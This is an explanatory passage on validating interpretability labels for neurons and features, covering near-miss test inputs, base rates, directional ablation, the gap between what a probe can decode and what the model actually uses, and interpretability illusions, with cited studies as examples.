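Random texts on which the unit is inactive are usually easy to tell apart from texts that fit the label, so they don't test the label very hard. Near misses are inputs chosen to separate the label from plausible alternatives. For the label "dogs", they might include texts about wolves and cats, a recipe for hot dogs, and a story that is about a terrier but never uses the word "dog".

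Some neurons also respond to words that mean the opposite of their label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues inspected 100 faulty explanations and found this problem in at least six. One neuron supposedly responded to "below" and related phrases but was also active on "above". A label such as "vertical position" might fit better, but a random sample of inputs might never have suggested it.

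Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was third-person singular verbs. New texts based on that label didn't activate the feature, because it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing new examples from a label takes little effort and catches this kind of error quickly.

It is a mistake to test a unit's label only on inputs that fit it, because the unit may also respond to other inputs. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed the label "snowy_mountain" for a unit that was active on 95% of pictures of snowy mountains, but the unit was also active on 53% of other pictures. If 1% of the pictures in a collection show snowy mountains, those pictures would make up less than 2% of the ones that activate the unit.

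### Changing the activation

A label can pass all of these checks even if the model makes no use of the information. To find out whether it does, the researcher changes the activation and sees whether the model's behavior changes as the label predicts. For a direction w of length 1, she can remove the component along it from the activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

She then runs the rest of the model on h′ instead of h. Removing a random direction in the same way shows how much damage any change of this kind would do.

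*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranked autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that matched only the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Most of the features that made up the probe's direction therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

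Information can also be present at a location after the model has finished using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A researcher who chose a layer only by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong one to explain how the model counts.

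Some features are easier to label by their effects on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, though the texts that activated it had no simple theme. In their tests, features with poor input-based labels tended to have slightly clearer effects.

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a direction can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the intervention produces the expected behavior by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion was too broad, since some intuitively good explanations also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Removing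 a direction and adding it back in normal amounts is less open to Makelov and colleagues' objection than pushing the activation far beyond its usual range.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* points out that the result of an intervention also depends on the inputs. Suppose removing a feature lowers the probability of the correct answer by 20 points on prompts about chemistry and raises it by 5 points on all others. If a fifth of the prompts are about chemistry, the average effect is zero. Checking the effect on each kind of input helps avoid wrongly concluding that a feature does nothing.

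A successful intervention shows that a feature matters, but not that it is the only one that does. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with methods that favor high-variance features, and so may never test the others. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other features that normally contribute to the same behavior. Lampinen and colleagues recommend also listing what the model can do and checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. In their simplest network, this check would have shown that the easy feature did not explain everything the network could do, because changing that feature never affected the answer about the hard one.
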